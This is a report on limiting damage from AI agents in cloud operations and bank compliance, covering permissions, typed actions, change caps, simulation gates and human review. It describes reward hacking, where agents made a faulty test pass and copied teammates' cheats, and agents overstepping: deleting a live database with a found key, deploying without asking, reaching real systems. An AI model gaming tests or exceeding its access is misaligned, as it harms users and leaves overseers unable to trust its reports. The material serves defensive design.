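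A conventional script with a fixed repair for each fault degraded 19.8% of healthy services, so much of this damage comes from changing a connected system, whether or not a language model makes the change. In a pilot study, services more than three steps away accounted for less than 2% of the degradation. That would make the damage easier to predict, but the study covered one application with 30 small components. Prediction also requires a complete map of the connections, which companies with fast-changing systems may not have.

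In large companies, one failure often sets off many alarms. *Assess and Summarize* (2023) examines more than 6,000 outages at Microsoft between January 2020 and October 2022. On average, each outage had 9.36 related incidents in the company's records, and a quarter had more than 10. Several incidents may concern the same service, so fewer services may have broken than these figures suggest. Engineers may still have to sort through many incidents before they can trace a failure to one changed setting.

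### Copying between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read each other's work, for example in a shared log of resolved findings, so agents can copy a shortcut that one of them takes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna, to test how easily this happens.

Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their programs to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

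When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, which software had labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests and "rejected" if they failed. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label mattered even when there was nothing to copy. With an empty file, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 did when the instructions said that the system accepts programs that pass the tests. A cloud scanner gives a similar signal when it marks a finding as resolved. If one agent silences an alert with a skip comment and the shared log shows the finding as closed, other agents may treat the comment as the approved solution. Vaid did not test cloud agents, so this is an inference from a similar mechanism.

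Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat, possibly because they could still learn from a rejected program how to pass the test. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

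Warnings worked better, but mainly when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one labeled "accepted".

Vaid also set up 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the programs of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest work, which left 191 free to choose. In the first round after the planted agent began cheating, 11% of those 191 cheated, or about 21 per network. Three rounds later the share was 30%, or about 57. When the honest agents sent warnings, it was held to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

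Copying probably does not explain all of the cheating. Only six agents in each network could see the planted agent's program directly, far fewer than the 21 that cheated in the next round. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, so some agents apparently worked out for themselves that honest work would fail.

The effect also faded when agents could no longer see the cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty file. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

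The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The percentages are a poor guide to how often remediation or compliance agents would copy each other, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was also a programming problem with an impossible test, whereas most cloud findings have an honest solution.

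An honest mistake could spread through the same kind of shared record, although Vaid did not test this. Naik and colleagues' system reuses earlier SAR narratives, so a misunderstanding in one could reappear in many others.

### How quickly people notice and respond

Stopping the agent in twenty minutes, as in the worked example, would be fast by cloud operations standards. New Relic's *Observability Forecast* (2025), a survey of 1,700 engineers and IT leaders, found that the median time to detect a high-impact outage was 28 minutes at organisations that monitored all their systems and 35 minutes at the others. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits from a large difference. An agent making 12 changes a minute would make 336 changes in 28 minutes and 420 in 35.

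Repair takes longer, and the times vary so much that an average can mislead. According to InfoQ, 53% of the incidents in the VOID, a collection of public incident reports, ended within two hours, but a minority lasted far longer. One incident can also greatly change an average. In the UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident Log* for its cloud platform, the mean time to repair was 1 hour 39 minutes in the third quarter of 2024, but 35 hours 36 minutes in the last quarter of 2023. The log lists only one incident for that earlier quarter, in which a monitoring program kept restarting and lost measurements.

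*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, a 2025 paper by Microsoft researchers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, analyses all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. Automated monitoring detected 74% of them before a customer reported a problem. A quarter of the April incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of the May incidents took more than about 49 hours.

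None of these figures measures how long people take to stop an agent. That should often take less time than the repair, because an engineer who suspects an agent can halt it before working out everything it broke. But the engineer first has to realise that an agent is the cause, and cannot tell that from a broken website alone.

Even with a perfect alarm, stopping an error takes time. Most of Cloudflare's December 2025 outage came after engineers had noticed the problem. For failures like this, which customers notice at once, a company gains most by responding faster or slowing the agent down. Halving the agent's speed to six changes a minute limits the damage as much as halving the time taken to stop it.

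Reporting errors usually build up more slowly, because the number of cases limits the agent more than its speed does. An agent that wrongly dismisses five reportable cases a day does little harm in 20 minutes, but it would miss about 5,000 reports in 2 years and 9 months, which is how long Commonwealth Bank's missing cash reports went unnoticed.

The bank then took six weeks to file its missing reports. Halving that time would have shortened the whole episode by about 2%, while halving the time it took to notice the error would have shortened it by nearly half. A compliance team therefore gains most from regular comparisons that expose an error early.

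Some cloud errors also stay hidden for a long time. A skip comment on a public bucket of customer records breaks nothing, so nobody has a reason to look until the records leak. By then the agent may have added the same comment to hundreds of other buckets.

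## Limits on what an agent can reach and how much it can change

An agent that has misread a rule will keep applying the misreading until it runs out of cases or something outside the model stops it. Restricting what the agent can reach and how much it can change limits the damage even if nobody has noticed the mistake, though it does not improve the agent's decisions.

### Instructions and permissions

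Writing "never delete a bucket" into an agent's prompt makes a deletion less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model may treat the rule as not covering the case at hand, or give more weight to other text in its input.

When a request reaches the cloud provider, the provider looks up the permissions of the account behind it and refuses anything they don't allow. The model's reasoning doesn't affect this check, so a persuasive argument for deleting a storage bucket won't help if the account lacks permission to delete it.

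AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends that companies put fixed controls outside the model and make every action pass through them, and it calls this the most important design principle for agent security. AWS sells a product built this way, but the reasoning applies to any provider.

Outside controls can also fail if someone misconfigures them. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a Gemini agent meant to stay inside a cybersecurity test. A configuration error gave it internet access, and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Assaraf argues that the test also needed a fixed list of permitted targets and an independent check before each action. Coralogix tests its own limits by trying to reach a forbidden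 result by several routes. A limit passes only if nothing outside changes.

### A separate role for the agent

Developers often let an agent use their own credentials. An administrator may have permission to delete any file in the company because colleagues trust her to know which files matter. An agent with her credentials can delete the same files without knowing which ones matter, and it can send thousands of requests in seconds. AWS therefore advises companies to assume that an agent may use every permission it holds, and to grant only those whose misuse they could accept.

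A company that gives an agent its own role can restrict the agent without restricting its staff. AWS offers a partial alternative for companies whose agents share a developer's role. It marks requests that arrive through the connection programs it runs for agents, and a policy can refuse marked deletions. But an agent that can run shell commands can send an unmarked deletion directly. Removing the delete permission from the role blocks both routes.

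AWS can apply several sets of rules to one role, and a request succeeds only if all of them allow it. A permission boundary, set by the security team, limits what a role can ever do. A session policy narrows the role further for one task. Organisation-wide rules set a maximum for every account the company owns. The table shows how these rules might combine for a remediation agent whose role still has broad permissions from testing.

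| Request | Role | Permission boundary | Session policy | Organisation rules | Succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the flagged bucket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Close another bucket | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Delete a bucket | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Turn off the activity log | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The boundary matters most if an agent can edit permissions. An agent that runs into an access error might grant itself the missing permission, but the boundary still applies as long as the agent cannot change it. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, and five other national agencies published joint guidance in May that lists this kind of privilege escalation among the risks of agents.

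A narrow role does not help if the agent can find a more powerful key, as the PocketOS agent did. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk because a key left in a file soon stops working. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a lifetime of 15 to 60 minutes. Expiry does much less to limit a mistake in progress, since an agent making 12 changes a minute can make 180 before a 15-minute credential expires.

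### Read-only access and the AWS triage agent

The simplest limit is to let an agent read data but not change it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at AWS does this with an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro.

Each alarm opens a ticket, and a program starts an agent session for it. The agent searches logs and other records, tests possible causes and posts its diagnosis on the ticket, linking each claim to the query behind it. One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses were stalling. The agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on duty decided what to do.

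The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. The other 3.1% can go through extra checks. The agent still writes to tickets and documentation.

The figure comes from one team and describes diagnosis, whereas a remediation agent also has to change something. It counts calls without measuring their consequences, and a single call can delete a database. It still suggests that a company could run most of an investigation with credentials that cannot break anything, and keep a separate, narrow credential for the fix.

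A planted or mistaken sentence in a log, ticket or customer message can also mislead an agent, because models do not reliably separate information from instructions. The AWS team's system caused this problem accidentally when it stored raw ticket text as lessons, which misled later sessions.

Permissions limit the damage a misled agent can do because misleading it doesn't change its role. If that role is read-only, nothing written in a ticket can make the agent delete a bucket. The agent can still post a wrong diagnosis that an engineer acts on, and it can leak what it has read if it has any way to send messages out.

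### Keeping test and production apart

An agent working on a test system should hold credentials that do not work on the live one. Abdelwahab notes that customers can limit Railway's narrowest tokens to one environment within a project, such as staging. If the PocketOS agent had held a staging-only token, its wrong guess would have produced an error and left the live database intact.

On AWS, companies can keep test and production in separate accounts, so a role in one cannot reach the other unless someone grants it access. They can also limit a role to certain regions, networks or hours of the day.

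Companies also need to check what a restriction covers. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, which prevents ordinary members from seeing its logs, settings and stored variables but still lets them deploy new code to it. An agent with an ordinary member's access could therefore break a live service without being able to read its configuration.

### Typed actions instead of shell commands

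A shell runs whatever command the agent writes, which makes it hard to restrict. For example, a rule might allow any line that starts with "npm test", a common way to run a program's tests. A shell accepts several commands on one line, so the rule would also allow a line that runs the tests and then contacts an unknown server.

According to Kiro's documentation, its parser prevents such additions from bypassing the rule and requires approval for options that can launch another program. Recent versions also block most commands that the parser cannot analyse well enough to check, and ask the agent to rewrite them. These precautions help, but the developers have to anticipate every way to hide one command inside another.

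A typed action is a small program that does one job and accepts only specific values, such as the name of a bucket. KodeKloud's *Least privilege for AI agents* advises developers never to give an agent a tool that accepts a free-form command. Developers who start writing a tool called "run" or "execute" should instead list the three or four things the agent needs to do and build a tool for each. An agent whose only tool restarts an application cannot delete one, even if an attacker has taken control of the model.

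An agent limited to predefined tools can still use a permitted action wrongly, so Abdelwahab's claim that the tools Railway offers to outside agents make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. Railway's own built-in agent also works from a specific set of tools. According to *Incident Report*, a post by murphycrews on Railway's forum, that agent reportedly diagnosed a missing storage bucket when the user already had one, created another, overwrote the working credentials and deployed the result without asking. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but a sensible list of permitted actions could easily include all of these operations.

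### Caps on the number of changes

tianpan.co's *Let the agent answer the page first* (2026) recalls that the 2017 outage of S3, Amazon's storage service, began with one overly broad removal command. Amazon's lesson was to limit what any single command can do. For a remediation agent, this means an action that closes one named bucket and does not accept a list or a pattern such as "every bucket whose name starts with shop".

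An agent limited to 10 changes an hour can still make 240 in a day if nobody reviews its work. A company therefore also needs to cap the total number of changes the agent can make between human reviews.

The cloud provider's permission system is unlikely to count the agent's changes, so the typed action has to. According to AWS's *Can I do that with policy?*, a policy evaluates each request using the information that comes with it, such as who sent it, which resource it concerns and the time. That information does not normally include how many changes the agent has already made.

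AWS policies can control who may add a firewall rule, but not whether that rule opens the port for remote logins to the whole internet. A typed action for firewall changes would have to check this itself.

All copies of an agent should share one counter for changes, since ten copies with separate caps of 10 could make 100. The program also has to check the counter and add to it in a single step, or two copies could both use the last permitted change. The AWS triage team uses a similar technique to avoid duplicate tickets. When ten agents notice the same incident, a shared tracker lets only one file a ticket.

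### Backups the agent cannot delete

A backup protects against a faulty agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete it. AWS offers a locked backup vault for this purpose. In its strictest mode, once a grace period has passed, AWS refuses any request to delete a backup before its retention period ends, even from the root user, the account's most powerful login.

AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a locked vault for additional backup copies that a company can share with its other accounts. Staff could then restore the data elsewhere if an agent damaged the original account.

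A company has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice an error. If backups expire after 30 days and nobody notices until day 40 that an agent corrupted a table, the last good copy is gone. Keeping backups for longer costs more, and locking them makes a mistake in the retention period permanent. In AWS re:Post's *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a customer who had accidentally set a backup to last forever asked how to remove it, and a reply explained that neither the customer nor AWS could.

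### An example policy for closing public buckets

The following policy is for an agent that may block public access to storage buckets and change nothing else. The cloud provider enforces the permissions. A small tool program holds the role's credentials and enforces the rest of the policy. The agent can only call that program's one action. The limits are examples.

```
PERMISSIONS OF THE ROLE (the cloud provider enforces these)
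  allow  read the public-access settings of any bucket
  allow  write the public-access settings of buckets on approved_list
  deny   delete anything
  deny   change any access role, policy or permission boundary
  deny   write the public-access setting for the whole account
  credentials expire after 15 minutes

ACTION close_bucket(name) (the tool program enforces these)
  if stop_flag is on                  -> refuse
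  if name is not on approved_list     -> refuse
  if changes_since_review >= 20       -> turn stop_flag on,

alert an engineer, refuse
  if changes_in_last_hour >= 10       -> refuse until the hour has passed
  save the bucket's current settings in a log the agent cannot edit
  if the save fails                   -> refuse
  add 1 to both counters
  turn on every public-access block for this bucket

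Only an engineer can edit approved_list, reset the review counter
or turn stop_flag off.
```

The "deny" lines matter if someone later gives the role more permissions, because on AWS a "deny" overrides any "allow". Until then, the provider already refuses anything that no line allows. A list of denials would not be enough by itself, because an agent could delete files without sending a delete request, by setting a lifecycle rule that makes them expire after a day. This role cannot set such a rule because no line allows it.

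The permissions cannot ensure that the agent only closes buckets, because adding a bucket's protection and removing it require the same permission, according to AWS's *DeletePublicAccessBlock*. Despite the operation's name, a rule that denies delete permissions would not stop the agent from removing the protection. Only the typed action limits the agent to closing buckets, so the tool program must keep its credentials out of the agent's reach.

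According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, the block overrides any public access that other policies grant, so the action does not need to edit the bucket's access policy. If a bucket is closed by mistake, an engineer can therefore reopen it by restoring the saved settings.

The engineer would leave the bucket with the shop's website pictures off the approved list, so the agent could not close it even if a scanner flagged it every day. Writing the list takes care because many buckets are public for a reason. AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023, so someone must have changed the setting on any newer bucket that is public.

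Even if the agent misreads the rule completely, it can close at most 20 buckets on the list before an engineer has to step in. It cannot silence the alert with a skip comment, because its role has no access to the code files or the scanner.

### An example policy for compliance reports

A bank can apply the same approach to suspicious activity reports by giving the agent no credential for the filing system. The agent drafts reports, and a program without a language model sends them. The policy below is a proposal, and its numbers are again illustrative.

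```
DRAFTING AGENT
  allow  read all accounts linked to the customer in the assigned case
  allow  write a draft and a recommendation for that case
  deny   read reports about other customers
  deny   close an alert
  deny   send email or chat messages
  holds no credential for the filing system

FILING PROGRAM
  for each report in the queue:
    if no named person has approved it          -> hold it
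    if the text has changed since the approval  -> hold it
    if it is held and due within 5 days         -> alert compliance staff
  if more than 25 reports are ready             -> hold the batch,

alert compliance staff
  send the batch and match every report with a receipt
```

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a similar level of autonomy for agents that make payments. A supervised agent may carry out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. AWS likewise recommends that a person make the final decision before an agent sends sensitive information outside the company.

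The batch limit should depend on how many reports the bank normally files. For a bank that files about 10 a day, a batch of 26 could mean the agent has started to treat every large cash deposit as structuring. The limit can delay valid reports, so the program alerts staff when it holds a batch or when the deadline for a held report is close.

Without a filing credential, the agent cannot file a bad report, but it could still dismiss a case that should be reported, so the policy doesn't let it close alerts. A bank that finds this too slow could let the agent close a fixed number of alerts each day, with a person checking a sample before it can close more the next day.

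An agent that can read only the account that raised the alert will miss others that matter, such as the restaurant owner's business account. If it can read every case file, one misleading sentence or careless draft could reveal another customer's report. Limiting the agent to one case and every account linked to that customer avoids most of both problems. The bank would also have to stop the agent from reusing narratives from earlier reports, which Naik and colleagues' system does, and accept less consistent wording.

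### What tight limits cost

Limits also block correct actions, as they did when AWS's agent could not restore the firewall rule in Takayama's test. Under the example bucket policy, if 300 buckets of customer records were suddenly exposed, the agent would close 10, wait an hour, close 10 more and stop, leaving 280 open until an engineer intervened. An ordinary backlog of 1,000 findings would need 50 reviews, one after every 20 changes. At 15 minutes each, they would take 12.5 hours of an engineer's time.

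Companies also have to maintain the limits by adding new buckets to the approved list and removing permissions that the agent no longer needs. AWS recommends a review every quarter and warns against adding permissions whenever an agent hits an access error, because companies rarely remove them later. The security company Sonrai estimates that people and programs leave more than 90% of their cloud permissions unused, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *AWS Bedrock agent permissions and the least privilege gap*.

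AWS has a tool that writes a narrow policy from a log of what a role has done. This saves work, but the log may not include an operation that the agent needs only once a year. If the agent did something it shouldn't have during the recorded period, the new policy may allow it again.

Some companies don't let agents make changes at all. Krafton, which publishes the video game PUBG: Battlegrounds, uses AI only to assist its engineers because it considers the risk of a wrong action that is hard to undo too high. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Krafton's average repair time still fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, without agents having write access. The company credits its whole incident-response system rather than AI, so it is unclear how much the assistants contributed.

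Another option is to loosen the limits as an agent proves reliable. AWS describes a design that scores each agent from 0 to 100. An agent with a score between 41 and 70 can make changes, but a person approves the risky ones. Above 90, it has full access and people review its work only afterwards. An agent moves up only after its score has stayed high for a period of time, but a safety problem moves it down immediately.

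A good record is weaker evidence than it looks if the agent's errors have a common cause. An agent may close 1,000 buckets correctly because it understood one rule, then misread the next rule in every case. By then it would have full access, and nothing in the top tier would cap the damage. AWS's own security principles are more cautious and say that some limits should probably stay in place for the foreseeable future, however well an agent performs, because certain actions would have unacceptable consequences.

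## Checks and approvals before an action takes effect

Limits on an agent's permissions cap the damage from a wrong action, but they don't stop wrong actions that the permissions allow. Under the example bucket policy, the agent could still take down the shop's pictures if an engineer had put that bucket on the approved list by mistake. A check before an action takes effect can stop some of these errors. Software can run the check, for example by simulating a change or recalculating a report, or a person can approve the action.

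### Trying a repair in a simulation

Chauhan's feedback loop reran the scanner after each repair to check whether the file still violated a rule. A simulation can also show what the repair would break. Cai and colleagues, who proposed the blast radius formula described earlier, built a simulation into a system called GuardedAct.

GuardedAct starts with a diagnosis of the fault, a map of the dependencies between services, and recent measurements. A language model uses these to rank possible repairs, which are limited to five types: restarting a service, draining it (moving work off it so that it can stop safely), shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, and restoring an earlier configuration.

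Before any repair runs, software builds a small copy of the system out of stand-in programs, replays the last five minutes of measurements and applies the repair to the copy. It then follows the effects through the map for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. The software then uses the blast radius formula to calculate B over every service within three steps of the repair.

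The table compares GuardedAct with three simpler methods in the same 500 trials on the social-network application.

| Method | Healthy services damaged | Faults repaired within 5 minutes | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 25.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Script with a fixed repair for each fault | 19.8% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Model limited to the five repair types | 14.2% | 78.0% | 0% |
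| GuardedAct | 5.2% | 87.4% | 35.0% |

More than half of the reduction in damage came from the short list of repair types, which needs neither a simulation nor a reviewer. The simulation and the gate, a rule that decides whether a repair may run without approval, removed another 9 percentage points. The simulation took 8.2 seconds per action on average, so the main burden was reviewing the 35% of actions that went to a person.

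Cai and colleagues do not explain how the test handled those actions. The average recovery time was 61.4 seconds, which seems too short for an engineer to read an alert and make a decision, so a company should expect slower recoveries.

All five faults made the application slow or unreliable, and none was an open security setting. For a security fix, the simulation's result depends on whether the map includes the connection the fix will cut. Visitors' browsers load the shop's pictures straight from the bucket, so a map of calls between the shop's own services could miss that connection, and the simulation would then find no damage. Sixty seconds is also too short to reveal damage that builds up slowly. The researchers also acknowledge that a repair can look harmless in the simulation and still run on the wrong service if the diagnosis is wrong.

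### What the gate lets through

GuardedAct's gate gives each repair a score called rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs that the model proposed for the same incident. The value r measures, from 0 to 1, how easily engineers can undo that type of repair. The researchers set it based on 30 past recoveries, at 0.90 for restoring a configuration, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. A repair runs automatically if its score is at least 0.6. Otherwise, a person decides.

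Suppose the model proposes two repairs for a shop's login service. Restarting it has a blast radius of 0.41, and limiting requests has a blast radius of 0.20. The restart scores 1 − (0.41 / 0.41) × 0.90 = 0.10, so a person has to decide whether to run it. Limiting requests scores 1 − (0.20 / 0.41) × 0.55 = 0.73, so it runs immediately.

The formula always approves a repair that restores a configuration, even if the simulation predicts that the repair will degrade every service on the map. B can never be larger than Bmax, so the lowest possible score for this type of repair is 1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.90, which is above the 0.6 threshold. This is a serious weakness because many cloud security fixes put a setting back to a safer earlier value. An engineer can reopen the shop's bucket in a minute, but the shop won't recover the sales it lost before anyone noticed.

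The score also depends on the other repairs the model proposes. If the model adds a third repair with a blast radius of 1.20, the restart's score rises to 1 − (0.41 / 1.20) × 0.90 = 0.69, and it now runs without approval even though it is as dangerous as before. If the model proposes only one repair, B equals Bmax and the score is r, so only a restored configuration can run automatically.

A fixed limit on B would close both gaps. GuardedAct already labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the published decision rule doesn't use the label. An operator could require a low-risk label as well as a score of 0.6.

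When the researchers raised the gate's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%, and the share of faults repaired fell from 94% to 65%. Removing the gate entirely lowered the repair rate by 14 to 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the higher repair rate at the looser threshold. The repair rates are therefore less trustworthy than the finding that the checks reduced damage.

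### Separate limits for separate risks

When several risks are combined into a single score, a good value on one measure can hide a bad value on another. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, set separate limits on three measures: how widely an action would spread, how likely it is that engineers would fail to undo it in time, and how uncertain its outcome is. The system estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions of five models differ. An action that exceeds any one limit cannot run, so one that would spread too widely is blocked even if it would be easy to undo.

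In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A restart matched the fault best, but its score for the risk that engineers could not undo it was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. The system ruled out the restart because it could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. Instead, the system drained the service's connections, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

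Dai and colleagues tested the method on a research application with 41 services and 11 kinds of fault. They measured the rate of false remediation, meaning actions that failed or made things worse. It was 21.4% for a language model without a gate, 18.3% for a fixed script and 11.2% for their method, which passed 36.5% of decisions to people.

Much of that gain may come from handing over cases to people. The rate appears to count every decision, including those handed over. If so, the actions that the system took itself went wrong in 11.2 / 63.5 = 17.6% of cases, close to the script's 18.3%. The method was still better than the other gated methods tested at choosing which cases to hand over. When the researchers adjusted them all to pass on about 34% of decisions, its rate was 11.4% and the others' rates were at least 13.8%.

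Operators can set a limit on the false remediation rate, but the actual rate can exceed it. A limit of 10% produced the 11.2% rate, and a limit of 5% produced 7.8%. Operators should therefore set the limit below the rate they can tolerate.

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on Microsoft's Azure network, describes a live system in which agents repair network equipment at a major cloud provider. Before an agent changes a device, software checks which customers depend on it, whether spare equipment can cover for it, and whether other work in progress would add to the impact. If the predicted impact is too large, the software blocks the change and passes it to an engineer.

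The check on other work in progress covers conflicts between simultaneous repairs, which GuardedAct misses because it simulates each repair separately. If two routers back each other up, restarting either one is safe, but restarting both at once cuts the connection. A company that runs several copies of a remediation agent needs this kind of check.

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without a person, that fewer than 5% of its repairs are unnecessary, and that none of those has visibly affected customers. These are an operator's claims about its own product, and Malik does not give the number of incidents or compare the system with another method. The three sets of error rates also measure different things, since Cai and colleagues counted healthy services that a repair damaged, Dai and colleagues counted decisions that failed or made things worse,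 and Malik counted repairs that nobody needed.

### Recalculating a report from source data

Nobody can simulate how a supervisor will use a report, but a bank can check the report before sending it. One such check is an independent recalculation, in which a second program recalculates the figures from the source records and compares them with the agent's.

In the quarterly return where an agent entered business loans as home mortgages, a program that adds up the agent's own loan table will reach the same wrong totals. A useful check recalculates the totals using loans from the lending system and collateral types from the property records. If the return lists a loan as a home mortgage but no home secures it, the two sets of totals will differ.

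The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives similar advice for AI models in general. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends comparing a model's output with that of another system. The FSB considers this most helpful when the other system uses different data or methods.

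A rough calculation shows why the check should be independent of the agent. If an agent gets 5% of figures wrong and an independent check misses one error in ten, 0.5% of figures are still wrong after the check. But if half of the agent's errors come from a rule that the checking program misreads in the same way, 5% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 2.75% of figures are still wrong, more than five times as many. Someone other than the agent's developers should therefore write the checking program from the text of the rule, preferably in ordinary code.

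For a SAR, a program can confirm the number, dates and total of the restaurant owner's deposits, but not whether she meant to evade a reporting rule.

Banks can also reconcile a new return with earlier ones:

last quarter's balance + new loans − repayments − write-offs = this quarter's balance

Suppose the bank reported $800 million of home mortgages last quarter. Since then it has lent $30 million, received $20 million in repayments and written nothing off, so the new return should show $810 million. If it shows $870 million, whoever has to explain the extra $60 million will find the business loans.

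The two checks catch different errors. Reconciliation exposes the misfiled loans only in the first quarter, because after that the opening balance includes them and the sums agree again. Recalculation exposes them every quarter. But if a data transfer drops 2,000 loans from the lending system, recalculating from that system will reproduce the gap, while the comparison with last quarter will show a sudden fall. Neither check helps unless a mismatch blocks the filing until someone explains it. Merrill Lynch's own analyses of its alert cut-off, for example, led to no changes for years.

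### Sampling the cases an agent wants to close

Recalculation checks what is in a report, so it misses the cases for which the agent recommends no report. A bank can hold those recommendations in batches until a person has re-examined a sample from each batch. American banks have 30 days to file, which leaves enough time for this if the bank takes a sample every week.

The sample size needed to check a batch before approving it depends on the agent's error rate. If the agent is wrong on 5% of the 1,000 alerts it proposes to close in a week, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. One mistake is reason enough to hold the batch and look for a common cause.

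Random sampling works less well when the agent has misread one uncommon rule. If 20 of the 1,000 alerts concern that rule and the agent is wrong about all 20, a random sample of 60 has a 29% chance of including none of them. If the bank instead samples at least one alert for each rule, it is certain to include one of the 20. This makes better use of the same 60 reviews because an agent's errors tend to cluster by rule.

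As with a draft report, the person who re-examines an alert should reach a decision before reading the agent's reasons. The bank should also add to the sample a few cases that it has already judged reportable. If the reviewer closes those too, the bank can learn little about the agent from the sample.

### Approval by a second person

Banks have long used a maker-checker rule, which bars whoever prepares an action from approving it. AWS normally had a similar rule for changes to live systems, but its engineers reportedly skipped it in the incident where the Cost Explorer environment disappeared.

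Agents make it easier to break the two-person rule by accident. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to block public access to a storage bucket, the agent opens a pull request under its own name, and the same engineer approves it. The records list two parties, but only one person has considered the change. The approval software should therefore treat the agent and whoever gave it the task as one party. A second agent that runs on the same model is also a weak checker, because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

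The reviewer needs enough information to notice a mistake. Access control guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, requires three things for a decision: the action, the object it affects, and the environment in which it happens. Ji and colleagues designed their test of vague instructions around these three, which they consider the minimum for acting safely. The same three are a good starting point for an approval request. The table shows an example request to close the shop's bucket, with invented figures.

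| What the reviewer needs to know | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Fix a public access finding | Block all public access |
| Object | shop-media | The bucket shop-media, which holds 4,100 product pictures |
| Environment | Not given | Live account |
| Who uses it now | Not given | 52,000 public downloads yesterday, nearly all from the shop's website |
| How to undo it | Not given | Restore the saved settings |

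A reviewer could reasonably approve the poor request, but the download figure in the useful one should stop anyone who reads it from approving. Software should look up these facts in the cloud provider's records, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will describe it wrongly. The PocketOS agent apparently misidentified the disk it was deleting as one used only for testing, so a request it wrote would have contained the same error.

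Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. When the reviewer was also given the explanations and tool results, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

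The reviewer of a SAR should see the transactions before the draft. Each statement in the draft should link to its source, and the reviewer should also see a list of any of the customer's accounts that the agent did not search.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In a March 2026 post, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

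A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

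The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

The tired human testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a large gap. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and an engineer who will have to repair the production system might read more carefully. On the other hand, closing the wrong bucket may be harder to catch than the clearly dangerous commands in the test, because it looks like routine work.

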